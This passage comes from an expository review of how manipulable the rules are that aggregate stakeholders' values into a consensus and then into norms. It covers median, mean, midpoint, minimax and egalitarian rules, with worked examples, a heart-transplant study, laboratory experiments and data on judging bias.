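|---|---|---|---|
| At least one returned outcome is acceptable | Strategyproof | Manipulable, even with two stakeholders and no constraints | Strategyproof |
| A large share of them is acceptable | Strategyproof | Manipulable, even with two stakeholders and no constraints | Strategyproof |
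| All of them are acceptable | Strategyproof | Strategyproof only with two stakeholders and no constraints | Strategyproof |
| The nearest one is as close as possible | Manipulable | Manipulable | Manipulable |

The two failures of leximax with two stakeholders come from one example. The first stakeholder wants 001 and the second wants 111. With honest reports the rule returns 011 and 101, each at distance 1 from both. If the first stakeholder claims to want 000, the rule returns all six outcomes that contain at least one 0 and at least one 1. These include 001, so one of the six outcomes is acceptable to the first stakeholder, whereas neither outcome was with honest reports.

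It's debatable whether this is much of a gain. If the city drew one of the returned outcomes at random, the liar's expected distance from their true goal would rise from 1 to 1.5. The lie therefore helps someone who cares only about getting exactly 001 but hurts someone who cares equally about every question.

The column for the all-or-nothing distance gives little support to egalitarian rules, because leximax stops being egalitarian there. When every distance is 0 or 1, leximax simply leaves as few stakeholders as possible at a distance of 1. It therefore gives the same result as the sum rule, returning the outcomes that the most stakeholders accept. A rule that minimised only the largest distance would also be strategyproof, but it would return every permitted outcome whenever none suited everyone.

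The bottom row shows that a stakeholder can also gain by misreporting under the sum rule once constraints limit the result. Suppose the stakeholders still want 001 and 111, but the city must choose between 000 and 111. With honest reports the totals are 4 for 000 and 2 for 111, so the sum rule returns 111, which is at distance 2 from the first stakeholder's goal. If that stakeholder reports 000 instead, the totals are 3 and 3, and the rule returns both outcomes, the nearer of which is at distance 1. The same lie works under leximax and under the all-or-nothing distance. With no constraint, the sum rule's results after an honest report would have included 001, so the stakeholder would have had nothing to gain by lying.

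When a stakeholder accepts several outcomes, the sum rule becomes manipulable on the other measures too. In another example from the same study, three friends plan a holiday, and each outcome records whether it is long, whether they go to the seaside and whether they go to the mountains. Marie accepts 000, 001 and 111, Alain accepts 001 and 110, and Pierre accepts 000 and 110. The sum rule returns 000, 001 and 110, but Marie does not accept 110. If she hides that she accepts 111, the outcome 110 is no longer close to anything on her list, and the rule returns only 000 and 001.

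Marie gained by claiming to accept fewer outcomes than she really did. Claiming to accept more never pays on the three main measures, under any rule of this type, egalitarian or not. This is because outcomes the stakeholder truly accepts are at distance 0 from their report either way, while those they dislike can only move closer to it, so the lie can help only the outcomes they don't want. A designer worried about misreporting therefore has more reason to suspect short lists of acceptable outcomes than long ones.

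Everaere and his co-authors conclude that egalitarian rules are more sensitive to manipulation than majority rules. They explain that the result of an egalitarian rule has to stay close to every report, while reports far from the majority often don't affect the result of a majority rule. The midpoint and the median differ in the same way.

### Minimax approval voting

Approval voting is a comparable case with no logical links between the items being decided. Voters approve as many candidates as they like, so each ballot is a list of yes-or-no answers. Committee seats usually go to the candidates with the most approvals. When the size of the committee is not fixed, electing every candidate whom a majority approves minimises the total Hamming distance to the ballots. This is the sum rule, which voting theorists call minisum. They call the rule that minimises the largest distance to any ballot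 minimax.

Brams, Kilgour and Sanver (2007), in *A minimax procedure for electing committees*, found that minisum is not manipulable under distance-based preferences but minimax is. Their version of minimax gives less weight to unusual ballots. A ballot's weight is the number of voters who cast it divided by its total distance to all the others. If four voters cast 100, 110, 101 and 101, the weights are 1/3 for the first ballot, 1/5 for the second and 2/3 for the shared one. A voter who casts an extreme ballot therefore loses some influence, but the rule is still not strategyproof.

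Under plain minimax, a single voter can change the result by misreporting one value, as in this example adapted from a proof in Barrot, Lang and Yokoo's *Manipulation of Hamming-based Approval Voting for Multiple Referenda and Committee Elections* (2017). Fifty of a hundred voters hold 00 and the other fifty hold 01. Both 00 and 01 are within distance 1 of every voter, and the tie-break selects 01. If one voter who holds 00 reports 10 instead, 01 is at distance 2 from that ballot, while 00 is still within 1 of every ballot and wins.

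The voter lied about the first question, on which everyone agreed, and got the result they wanted on the second. Under minisum the same lie achieves nothing, because the vote on the second question is still tied.

Compromises between minisum and minimax are generally manipulable too. Barrot and colleagues studied a family of rules that sort the distances from largest to smallest and give each position a weight. Minisum weights all positions equally, and minimax puts all the weight on the first. They proved that, except for minisum, every rule in the family that never gives a smaller distance more weight than a larger one is manipulable. However, with an odd number of voters, some weights are so nearly equal that the rule always gives the minisum result, so it can't be manipulated either. In their simulations, the number of manipulable elections rose almost linearly from minisum to minimax.

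Barrot and colleagues do not treat manipulability alone as a serious objection to minimax, because strategyproof rules are rare. They worry more about how much power it gives the least satisfied voter. If nine voters want 11 and one wants 00, minimax returns a result such as 01 instead of the nearly unanimous choice. This happens even when everyone is honest, and it is also why that voter's lies can be so effective.

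### Are profitable lies too hard to find?

Brams and colleagues argue that minimax is probably almost as safe as minisum in practice, because it is so complex to compute. Their main example is a 2003 election in which 161 members of the Game Theory Society chose 12 new council members from 24 candidates. There were about 16.8 million possible ballots, and no voter could have worked out the best one by hand.

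If the committee could be any size, a computer could find the plain minimax result in a few seconds by comparing 16.8 million committees with 161 ballots, which takes about 2.7 billion simple comparisons. Testing every possible false ballot would multiply this work by 16.8 million, but a liar needs only one that works, and could start with exaggerations of their true view. Many value systems are also much smaller than this election. One with eight yes-or-no judgements allows at most 256 reports, and a stakeholder who knew the others' reports could try them all.

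Theoretical results do not yet support the defence either. Botan and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about how stakeholders compare sets of results, deciding whether a stakeholder can manipulate the equity rule is no harder than a certain class of very difficult problems. This is only an upper limit, so the problem may be easier. They note that the hardness of manipulating their egalitarian rules is still an open question. Even a proof of hardness would normally cover only the worst case as the number of questions grows, so typical cases could still be easy.

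Researchers have proved that computing the results of egalitarian rules is hard, and for the maximin rule this holds even when no logical links connect the questions. A designer who uses one of these rules therefore needs good software to compute the consensus, and a stakeholder can use similar software to look for a misreport that would help them.

Botan and colleagues describe how to do both with answer set programming, a method in which the user states the conditions a solution must meet and a general-purpose solver searches for one. Their program generates possible false reports, works out the results with and without each one, and discards those that do not benefit the liar. They intended it for designers who want to check whether somebody could gain by lying, and left tests of its speed to future work.

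Some searches also involve far fewer reports than the total possible. Under the sum rule, a stakeholder who can gain by misreporting can do so by naming just one of the outcomes they truly accept, when gain is measured by whether at least one returned outcome is acceptable or by whether all are. Marie would have had only three reports to try, and 001 alone would have worked.

*The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* also argues that strategyproofness is a more pressing concern for software agents with goals and the ability to reason than for people, because such agents might use their computing power to find and exploit weaknesses in a rule. Simpler software agents, such as databases that pool their records, have no preferences about the result and so no reason to lie.

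## Do stakeholders care about the consensus itself or about the norms it selects?

The case for the median assumes that people want the consensus to be close to their own values. But a city computes a consensus to choose norms, and a resident may care only about which norm the city adopts. That resident might accept a consensus further from their values to get a norm they prefer, so the proof that people never gain by misreporting their values under a median may not apply to them.

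### From a value system to a norm

In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) take a value system and a set of candidate norms, and compute how much each norm promotes each value, on a scale from −1 to 1. For an obligation, this promotion degree is half the difference between the judgement of performing the action and the judgement of not performing it. A prohibition gets the same number with the opposite sign. A permission gets a fraction of the obligation's number, and the decision-maker chooses the fraction. A norm's score is the sum of its promotion degrees, each weighted by the importance of the value.

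In the example, people find garbage blocking their path, and the relevant values are civility and timeliness. Under civility, cleaning up the garbage rates 0.8 and leaving it rates 0, so an obligation to clean it up promotes civility by 0.4. Under timeliness, cleaning it up rates −0.5 and leaving it rates 0.5, so the obligation demotes timeliness by 0.5. In the last column of the table, civility is twice as important as timeliness.

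| Candidate norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation to clean garbage in one's way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Obligation to clean all garbage in sight | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Permission to kick garbage aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A city cannot always adopt every norm with a positive score. An obligation to clean garbage is incompatible with a permission to kick it aside, and an obligation to clean everything in sight makes the narrower obligation to clean what is in one's way redundant. Serramia and colleagues give each candidate norm a variable that is 1 if the city adopts it and 0 if it does not. Standard optimisation software then finds the combination with the highest total score that contains no incompatible or redundant pair. In the garbage example, it selects the obligation to clean what is in one's way. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision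 making to help establish norm-based regulations*, had already used this technique to weigh moral values alongside the cost of norms.

The importance of each value depends on its rank in the consensus. In the conversion that Serramia and colleagues use as an example, the lowest value counts 1, and each higher value counts one more than all those below it together, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The choice of norm is therefore very sensitive to small changes when two values are nearly tied. If the consensus gives religiosity 0.51 and permissiveness 0.49, religiosity counts double, just as it would at 0.94 and 0.06. A misreport that moves the consensus by 0.02 could reverse the importance of the two values. A designer can avoid this by multiplying the promotion degrees directly by the consensus weights, as the examples below do.

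### With two values, lying to the median still never pays

Let w be the consensus weight on civility and 1 − w the weight on timeliness. The three norms in the table then score 0.9w − 0.5, 1.5w − 1 and 1 − 2w, and the norm the city adopts depends on w:

- Below 0.5, it permits people to kick garbage aside.
- From 0.5 to about 0.56, it adopts no norm, because every candidate has a negative score.
- From about 0.56 to 0.83, it obliges people to clean garbage in their way.
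- Above 0.83, it obliges them to clean all garbage in sight.

A stakeholder who assigns 0.9 to civility scores the wider obligation at 0.35, the narrower one at 0.31, no norm at 0 and the permission at −0.8. They therefore like the result less and less as the consensus falls from 0.9.

The same holds for any list of norms, provided that everyone shares the same judgements. Each norm's score is a straight line in w, so the difference between two norms' scores changes at a constant rate. Suppose a consensus at c selects norm N, and a consensus further from the stakeholder on the same side selects norm M. N scores at least as well as M at c, and M scores at least as well as N at the further point. N's lead over M therefore cannot shrink as w moves from the further point through c to the stakeholder's own weight, so N is at least as good as M by the stakeholder's own values. If the consensus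 is a median, a lie either leaves it unchanged or moves it further away on the same side, so lying can never produce a better norm. Ties between norms do no harm if the tie-break depends only on the consensus.

Under other rules, caring only about norms can weaken the incentive to lie, because a lie helps only if it moves the consensus past a point where the norm changes. In Abia Alonso's thesis, for example, the European survey data give divorce an average rating of −0.01 under religiosity and 0.51 under permissiveness, and adoption by homosexual couples −0.29 and 0.20. If a norm-setter treats these averages as shared judgements, adoption scores 0.20 − 0.49w, where w is the weight on religiosity. This score is positive only when w is below about 0.41.

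If all 34 countries report honestly, the midpoint is 0.58, so the method would permit divorce and prohibit adoption by homosexual couples. If Czechia falsely reports 0, the midpoint falls to 0.47, but both norms stay the same. The midpoint cannot go any lower while Georgia reports 0.94, so if Czechia cared only about these two norms, it would gain nothing by lying.

The two-value result fails when stakeholders disagree about what a value implies. Suppose the consensus judgements are that carrying guns promotes freedom by 1 and demotes security by 1, so the city permits guns when the consensus weight on security is below 0.5. One stakeholder puts a weight of 0.8 on security but wants guns permitted because they believe guns promote security. Two others report 0.4 and 0.6. If the first stakeholder honestly reports 0.8, the median is 0.6 and the city prohibits guns. If they falsely report 0,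 the median is 0.4 and the city permits guns.

### With three values, a lie can pay

Three stakeholders each divide a total weight of 1 among three values. The first reports (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the second reports (0.6, 0, 0.4), and the third truly holds (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The city must choose between two norms. Norm A promotes each of the first two values by two thirds, so its score is two thirds of their combined weight. Norm B promotes only the third value, so its score is that value's weight.

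| | Third stakeholder honest | Third stakeholder reports (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Median of each weight | (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) |
| Score of norm A | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Score of norm B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Norm adopted | B | A |
| Total distance of the medians from the third stakeholder's values | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Norm A scores 0.47 and norm B scores 0.30 under the third stakeholder's own weights. The lie produces the norm they prefer but doubles the distance between the consensus and their values, so a stakeholder who wanted a close consensus would not tell it.

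The lie works because norm A depends only on the sum of the first two weights. The third stakeholder would like more weight on the second value, but the other two reports keep that value's median at 0.2 or less. Overstating the first value instead works just as well. This dependence on the sum breaks the separability that the proof for several medians requires.

The medians in this example do not add up to 1, but rescaling them would not help because it multiplies both norms' scores by the same factor. Moving-phantom rules would also not help, because their guarantee depends on total distance. In the earlier budget example with privacy, safety and fairness, if one norm promotes fairness by 1 and its rival promotes privacy and safety by 0.28 each, the fairness norm wins when the consensus weight on fairness is above about 0.22.

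With honest reports, that weight is 0.10 under the utilitarian rule and 0.20 under independent markets, so the rival norm wins either way. If the stakeholder who puts half their weight on fairness claims to care only about fairness, the weight rises to 0.25 under both rules and the fairness norm wins. The other two stakeholders, who put little or no weight on fairness, prefer the rival norm, so one stakeholder has overruled the majority by misreporting.

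No other way of combining the weights can prevent misreporting in general. If three candidate norms each promote a different value, a stakeholder's weights can rank them in any order. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then applies to the whole procedure from reported weights to adopted norm, so only a dictatorship is strategyproof. The theorem does not apply with two values, because a norm that wins in the middle of the scale is never anyone's last choice among the norms that can win.

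### When everyone has a norm in mind

In a 2007 article on yes-or-no judgements, Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a rule from the incentive to do so. In their example, a three-member university committee must grant tenure to a candidate who is good at both teaching and research. One member thinks the candidate is good at both, another only at teaching, and the third only at research. If the committee votes separately on teaching and research and derives its decision from the results, the candidate gets tenure, although two of the three members think the candidate does not deserve it.

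The third member can block tenure by falsely voting against the candidate's research. This lie benefits a member who cares only about the final decision, whom Dietrich and List call outcome-oriented, but harms a reason-oriented member, who cares only about getting the reasons right. Voting on the reasons is strategyproof only for reason-oriented members, while voting directly on tenure is strategyproof for both.

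Values are reasons for choosing a norm, just as teaching and research are reasons for granting tenure. Dietrich and List show that when every member is outcome-oriented, opponents of tenure vote against both reasons and supporters vote for both, so the vote on reasons produces the same decision as a direct vote on tenure. Stakeholders who care about the norm could similarly report whichever values favor the norm they want, which would turn a survey of values into a vote on the norm. This might do little harm to the choice of norm, but it would leave the city with a record of values that nobody holds.

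That record matters if the city uses it for later decisions, and stakeholders then have more to lose by lying. Suppose the city will choose between many pairs of norms, and the differences between their promotion degrees are equally likely to point in any direction. The share of choices that go against a stakeholder's values is then the angle between their weights and the consensus weights, divided by 180 degrees. In the three-value example, the third stakeholder gets norm A by lying, but the lie raises this share from about one in eight to about one in six.

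A stakeholder who expects many decisions therefore cares about something like how close the consensus is to their own values. The median's guarantee still doesn't match this exactly, because the guarantee covers each weight separately and the angle depends on the proportions among the weights.

### Measuring distance by decisions

Abia Alonso and colleagues point out that a consensus value system does not guarantee consensus decisions. They propose choosing the value system whose decisions differ least from those the individual value systems would lead to, a principle they call Minimal Decision Divergence. In participatory budgeting, a city would compare the projects each resident's values would fund with those the consensus would fund. The principle is meant to make decisions representative, and whether it also deters lying is a separate question.

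Abia Alonso's thesis contains a related method that assumes shared judgements and compares the scores each value system gives to actions, instead of comparing the weights. In the three-value example, the weights add up to 1, so both norms' scores depend only on the third weight. At p = 1 the method picks the median of that weight, which is 0.4 whether or not the third stakeholder lies. Both norms then score 0.4, so the lie cannot break the tie.

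More generally, the incentive to misreport disappears if the city faces one yes-or-no decision, or several unconnected ones, and minimises the total number of disagreements. The result is then a majority vote on each decision.

The incentive to misreport returns when three norms are mutually exclusive. Suppose four stakeholders' values favour norm X, four favour Y and one favours Z. If a value system counts as diverging from the consensus whenever it selects a different norm, minimising total divergence means choosing the norm with the most supporters. X and Y tie. If the tie-break selects X and Z's supporter prefers Y to X, that supporter can report weights that favour Y, and the consensus will select Y.

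When p is infinite, stakeholders can again gain by exaggerating. In the thesis's example, commuting by private car promotes individual freedom by 1 and demotes environmentalism and transport efficiency by 1 each. Suppose the highest score any stakeholder gives to car commuting is 0.6 and the lowest is −0.2. The consensus score is the midpoint, 0.2, which favours permitting it. If the stakeholder at −0.2 claims to put no weight on freedom, their score falls to −1, the midpoint falls to −0.2, and the city has reason to restrict private cars.

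Judging by decisions can also leave the weights undetermined. The score of commuting depends only on the weight on freedom, so the method can split the remaining weight between environmentalism and transport efficiency in any way. If the city later has to choose between norms on which those two values disagree, the software's arbitrary split could decide the outcome. Abia Alonso recommends comparing scores when the city knows its options in advance, and comparing weights when it does not. The two methods can give very different results. With four values and the European data at p = infinity, comparing scores instead of weights cuts the weight of permissiveness from 0.215 to 0.090 and moves liberalism from third place to first. The methods agree when there are only two values or two stakeholders, or when p = 2.

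### Weights for allocating donor hearts

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) turned people's stated priorities into a policy. They showed 26 members of academic communities pairs of possible results for the US heart transplant system. One option might offer more life years per donor, and the other more transplants for disadvantaged patients. From about 40 answers per person, their algorithm estimated how much weight each respondent gave to six outcomes. They averaged these weights, trained a policy to maximise the weighted outcomes, and compared it with two other policies in a simulation based on patient records from 2019.

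| Outcome | Average weight | Current US policy | Policy based only on life years | Policy optimised for the average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within one year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
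| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |

By the respondents' average weights, the optimised policy achieved 95% of the best result possible with perfect foresight, against 66% for the current policy.

The study uses the mean because it assumes that respondents care about outcomes. If a respondent's satisfaction with a policy is the weighted sum of its six outcomes, total satisfaction ranks policies in the same order as the average weights do, so the mean selects the policy with the highest total satisfaction.

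The median would probably give less weight to patients who are hard to match than the mean does. Respondents' weights on that outcome average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, which suggests that a few cared about it a lot and most cared little.

But taking the mean gives respondents a reason to exaggerate. A respondent who thinks life years should count for more than the group thinks they should can raise their weight in the mean by always choosing the option with more life years. Zilberstein and colleagues tested the estimated weights on ten further questions per person, and the weights predicted 76% of the answers. That test measures consistency, so a respondent who always exaggerated in this way would pass it perfectly. Zilberstein and colleagues mention strategyproof rules as an alternative to the mean but do not try one.

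One liar among 26 would have had little effect. If a respondent with average weights claimed to care only about life years, the average weight on life years would rise from 0.37 to no more than about 0.39. Even a policy based only on life years gains 0.11 life years per donor over the optimised one, and it lowers the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients by 5.4 percentage points. A lone liar also has less influence over a policy that can change by small steps than over a choice between two norms, where a tiny shift in the weights can reverse the result.

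The respondents had little reason to lie anyway, because their answers went into a simulation. Lung allocation is a more realistic test. The US already ranks lung patients by a weighted score, and officials used exercises open to anyone to help set the weights. Participants say which of two patient attributes, such as blood type and distance, should matter more. A transplant centre that took part would presumably care more about which patients receive lungs than about whether the published weights resemble its own.

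### What evidence would settle the point

According to Dietrich and List, which preferences people have in a given setting is an empirical question. Advocates of deliberative democracy often expect people who discuss a decision together to care about the reasons for it, while economists usually expect them to care about the outcome. Published work on value aggregation does not appear to have tested either expectation.

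They also describe someone whose wishes follow from neither. The owner of an oil company may believe that carbon emissions cause global warming and still not want the group to conclude so, because that would raise the company's taxes. Similarly, a landowner might sincerely put nature first and still want a road that raises the price of their land. For such a person, even the two-value result fails, because their values do not determine which norm they want.

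Using the three-value example, researchers could ask people whose weights are close to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) to choose between a consensus of (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) with norm B and one of (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) with norm A. The proof for the median applies to those who choose the closer consensus, and the counterexample applies to those who choose norm A. Researchers would have to check that participants understood the weights, since a norm is much easier to picture than a list of numbers.

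A second experiment could test whether what stakeholders care about affects what they report. Researchers would record everyone's weights before announcing any use for them. They would then tell randomly chosen groups that the consensus will decide between two norms, with a different pair for each group, and ask for the weights again. People who care about the consensus itself should give much the same answers both times. People who care about the norms should shift their reports towards whichever announced norm they prefer, and in different directions in different groups. A control group that hears of no particular norm would show how much answers change without that information.

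The answer may depend on whether stakeholders know which decisions the consensus will be used for. If a city announces two road plans and then surveys residents' values, it encourages them to think about which plan they want. If it collects values for use over ten years, before anyone knows what the decisions will be, residents have little to aim for except a consensus close to their own values.

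## How far one false report moves the consensus, and whether people make them

A lie helps stakeholders only if it moves the consensus, whether they care about the consensus itself or about a norm. Even under a manipulable rule, each liar may gain almost nothing, and a lie that would help someone does no harm if nobody tells it. The argument over egalitarian rules therefore depends partly on how far one report can move the consensus in a group of realistic size, and on what people report when exaggerating would help them.

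### One report among 34 and among 100,000

When the consensus is the mean of the reports, one report can move it by at most the length of the scale divided by the number of stakeholders. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.029 with 34 stakeholders and 0.00001 with 100,000.

When the consensus is the median, changing one report can move it no further than the next report. If the median is taken as the lower of the two middle reports, a false report of 1 from Czechia would raise the median of the 34 European countries from Lithuania's 0.48 to Russia's 0.51, which is further from Czechia's true value of 0.22. In a group of 100,000 the next report is usually very close, but size alone does not guarantee this. If 50,000 people hold 0.1 and 50,000 hold 0.9, one person who holds 0.1 but reports 0.9 moves the median from 0.1 to 0.9. Nobody would tell this lie to bring the consensus closer to their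 own value, but a careless respondent or a data-entry error could have the same effect.

When the consensus is the midpoint, the largest useful shift is half the distance between the extreme report and the end of the scale, regardless of the number of stakeholders. Czechia's false report of 0 moves the midpoint by 0.11, and would still do so if another 99,966 stakeholders joined with reports between 0.22 and 0.94.

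Population size matters indirectly, because a larger population is more likely to include someone already at the end of the scale. In the table, "thin out" means that reports are most common at 0.5 and become steadily rarer towards 0 and 1.

| Rule and pattern of honest reports | Largest shift towards the liar's own value, 34 stakeholders | The same, 100,000 stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Median, with a fixed tie-break | 0 | 0 |
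| Mean | at most 0.029 | at most 0.00001 |
| Midpoint, lowest report 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Midpoint, reports thin out towards the ends | typically 0.05 | typically 0.001 |
| Midpoint, reports spread evenly | typically 0.014 | typically 0.000005 |
| Midpoint, somebody already at the end | 0 | 0 |

The midpoint of a large population's views can be as hard to move as the mean, or a hundred times easier, depending on how many people hold views near the ends.

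If one person is at 0 and another is at 1, nobody can move the midpoint by exaggerating, but the midpoint is also 0.5 whatever everybody else thinks. The European example would have given this result if Lera-Leri and colleagues had treated respondents instead of countries as stakeholders, because a respondent who answers yes or no has a priority of 1 or 0. The midpoint rule is therefore informative mainly when the stakeholders are a few groups with averaged views, and in those cases one false report can move the midpoint a long way.

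The rules also differ in how they respond when more people lie. Once one stakeholder has reported 0, nobody can lower the midpoint further. Under the mean, the effects of lies add up. If 10,000 of 100,000 people hold 0.5 and report 1, the mean rises by 0.05.

### How often one report reverses a ranking

A ranking changes only in whole steps, so one false report usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally reverses two values. The chance of a reversal falls as the group grows.

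A rough calculation for the Borda count with four values shows how quickly the effect of one false report shrinks as the group grows. Suppose a stakeholder ranks privacy first and safety second, and everyone else is equally likely to submit any of the 24 possible rankings. By moving safety to last place, the stakeholder changes the margin between the totals for privacy and safety by 2 points. That margin typically grows with the square root of the number of stakeholders, and its standard deviation is about 11 points among 34 stakeholders and about 580 among 100,000. The chance that the margin is small enough for the 2 points to matter is about one in 13 in the small group and one in 700 in the large one.

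If opinion leans even slightly towards one value, the chance that one false report changes the consensus in a large group falls much further. An average lead of 0.02 points per person adds up to 2,000 points among 100,000 people, which no single report is likely to overturn.

These figures depend on how opinions are assumed to arise, and people's values are not random. *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform* (Laiho, 2026) reviews the measures researchers use to compare voting rules and finds that they rest on different assumptions and do not settle which rules are more manipulable.

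### What a liar has to know

When the consensus is the mean of the reports, a stakeholder in a large group who wants to pull it toward their own value needs to know only which side of it they are on. They can then report the end of the scale on that side without risk of overshooting, because one report moves the mean so little.

Misreporting takes slightly more care under the midpoint rule. In the European data, a report of 0 helps any country whose true priority is below 0.525, but it would leave a country at 0.57 ten times as far from the consensus as an honest report would. A report of 1 raises the midpoint to 0.61, which helps any country above 0.595. Countries near the consensus need to know the lowest and highest reports to choose a good lie, but most others can just report 0 or 1. Lying well is far easier under both rules than under the Kemeny rule.

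De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, tested whether knowing other people's positions affects how much people exaggerate. They put 168 students in groups of 21, gave each student a position from 0 to 20, and asked them to vote for a number in that range. The group's result was the average vote, and students earned more the closer it was to their own position. Half of the students knew that the positions covered every number from 0 to 20 exactly once, and the other half did not know how the positions were distributed. Almost the same share of each half voted for the end of the scale on their own side, 44.4% of those who knew and 44.0% of those who did not.

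### Average against median in the laboratory

De Sinopoli and colleagues also ran their game with the median in place of the average, with another 84 students. Two other experiments make a similar comparison. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, asked groups of five to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, had groups of five choose a number from 1 to 100 over about 80 rounds. In all three experiments, the researchers assigned each participant an ideal result and paid them for getting the group's result close to it. Participants therefore had a reason to prefer results nearer their ideal, as the case for the median assumes.

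| Experiment | Participants | Result under the mean | Result under the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Sinopoli and colleagues | 252 | 8–9% of votes exactly honest | 19.6% exactly honest |
| Puppe and Rollmann | 120 | 6.2% exactly honest | 19.0% exactly honest (rescaled median) |
| Louis and colleagues | 135, a third of them under a trimmed mean | Votes on average 20.3 points from the true ideal | Votes on average 12.5 points from the true ideal |

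People exaggerate when the consensus is the mean of their reports, and they learn to do it. In the experiment by De Sinopoli and colleagues, about a quarter of votes were at the end of the scale when students received no feedback. When students kept the same position and saw the result after each round, that share rose from about 30% to 51% within five rounds among those who did not know the others' positions. Among Puppe and Rollmann's participants who knew only their own ideals, honest votes under the mean fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth.

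Students with the most to gain exaggerated most. Of those whose positions were within three points of either end, 58% voted for the end itself, compared with 23% of those within two points of the centre. Some students near the centre expected an average of 10 and still voted for 10, or even for the opposite end. A student at 9 who expects an average of 10 loses little by voting this way.

Under the median, four votes in five were false, even though honest reporting is a student's safest strategy there. But many of these lies could not affect the result. Louis and colleagues found that the person in the middle of each group, whose vote matters most, reported a value 2.8 points from their ideal on average. The two people at the extremes were 18.6 points off, about as far as under the mean. The group's result was 2.3 points from the true median, whereas under the mean it was 8.5 points from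 the true mean.

Puppe and Rollmann found the same pattern in a harder problem. Under their median rule, about 60% of votes were at least as good for the voter as an honest vote, assuming the others were honest. When participants knew one another's ideals, 42% of those whose votes could decide the result voted honestly, compared with 19% of the rest. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had misreported to irritate the others.

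Their experiment also tested whether people find the lies that can benefit them when the medians are rescaled. In one group, the participants' ideals were (20, 20, 60), (10, 65, 25), (10, 8, 82), (70, 10, 20) and (5, 10, 85). The medians are 10, 10 and 60, which rescale to (12.5, 12.5, 75). If the first participant reports (35, 35, 30), the medians become 10, 10 and 30, which rescale to exactly that participant's ideal. No participant in this role or a similar one found such a lie, even when they could see everyone's ideals.

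Complexity also partly protected the mean. In one set of ideals, two of the five participants had to vote for a project other than their favourite to get the best result. In that set, 11% of votes matched the predicted strategy, compared with 36% across all four sets. Many participants still found a lie that worked, since 28% of votes in that set were the best reply to what the group had done in the previous round.

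Louis and colleagues also tested a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Designers often use trimming to discourage exaggeration, but it had little effect here. Votes were on average 19.5 points from the voter's true ideal with trimming and 20.3 points without it. Under both rules, the group's result was mostly what theory predicts when everyone exaggerates, and the honest result explained only about a quarter of it.

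None of the three experiments tested the midpoint. People gain more by exaggerating under the midpoint than under the mean whenever the scale leaves room at its ends for more extreme reports, and the best lie is nearly as easy to find, so there is little reason to expect them to be more honest.

### Judges with a favourite

Sport offers a test with professionals and real prizes, whereas laboratory participants play for small sums with positions they don't care about. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied freeski halfpipe, in which judges score each run out of 100. They compared the scores judges gave athletes from their own country with the scores other judges gave the same runs. Their data cover 29,383 scores from 55 judges in World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games between the 2012/13 and 2023/24 seasons.

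Until 2018, a run's result was the plain average of five scores. During that period, judges scored compatriots 0.365 points higher than the other judges did, and they gave the highest of the five scores in 28% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A bias of that size raises a five-judge average by only about 0.07 points.

From the 2018/19 season, the sport's governing body used six or occasionally seven judges and dropped the highest and lowest scores. The bias fell to 0.125 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fall of 0.24 points has a standard error of 0.17 and isn't statistically significant in the combined data. It is significant for some groups of scores, such as the men's finals, where the bias dropped from 0.635 to 0.105. Krumer and colleagues conclude that dropping the extremes made judges more honest. However, from about the second season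 of the new rule, an automatic alert also flagged scores that were far from the others, which may explain part of the fall. Some of the bias might also be sincere, because judges might admire the style of skiers they know from home.

Compared with the students, who often went straight to the end of the scale, these judges exaggerated very little. Part of the reason is surely that the federation publishes each judge's marks, a head judge monitors them, and several colleagues score the same run. A stakeholder who rates the importance of privacy at 0.95 faces no such check, because nobody else can observe how much it matters to them.

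Multi-criteria decision analysis comes closer to the aggregation of values. In its multi-actor form, each group of stakeholders chooses its own criteria for judging a project and weights them. *Possible bias in multi-actor multi-criteria transportation evaluation* examines how the choice of participants, criteria and weights could bias the result, and proposes ways to avoid strategic bias. But few studies measure how often stakeholders misreport their weights, so the experiments on averages are a better guide to the size of the problem.

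### When everyone lies to a median

With an even number of stakeholders, many designers would rather take the halfway point between the two middle reports than favour one side, even though this makes the median manipulable. Bailey and Tovey asked how much this harms the group when everybody reports strategically. They measured the harm by the price of anarchy, which is the worst-case ratio of total disagreement with the strategic result to total disagreement with the honest result. A ratio of 1 means that lying does no harm to the group as a whole.

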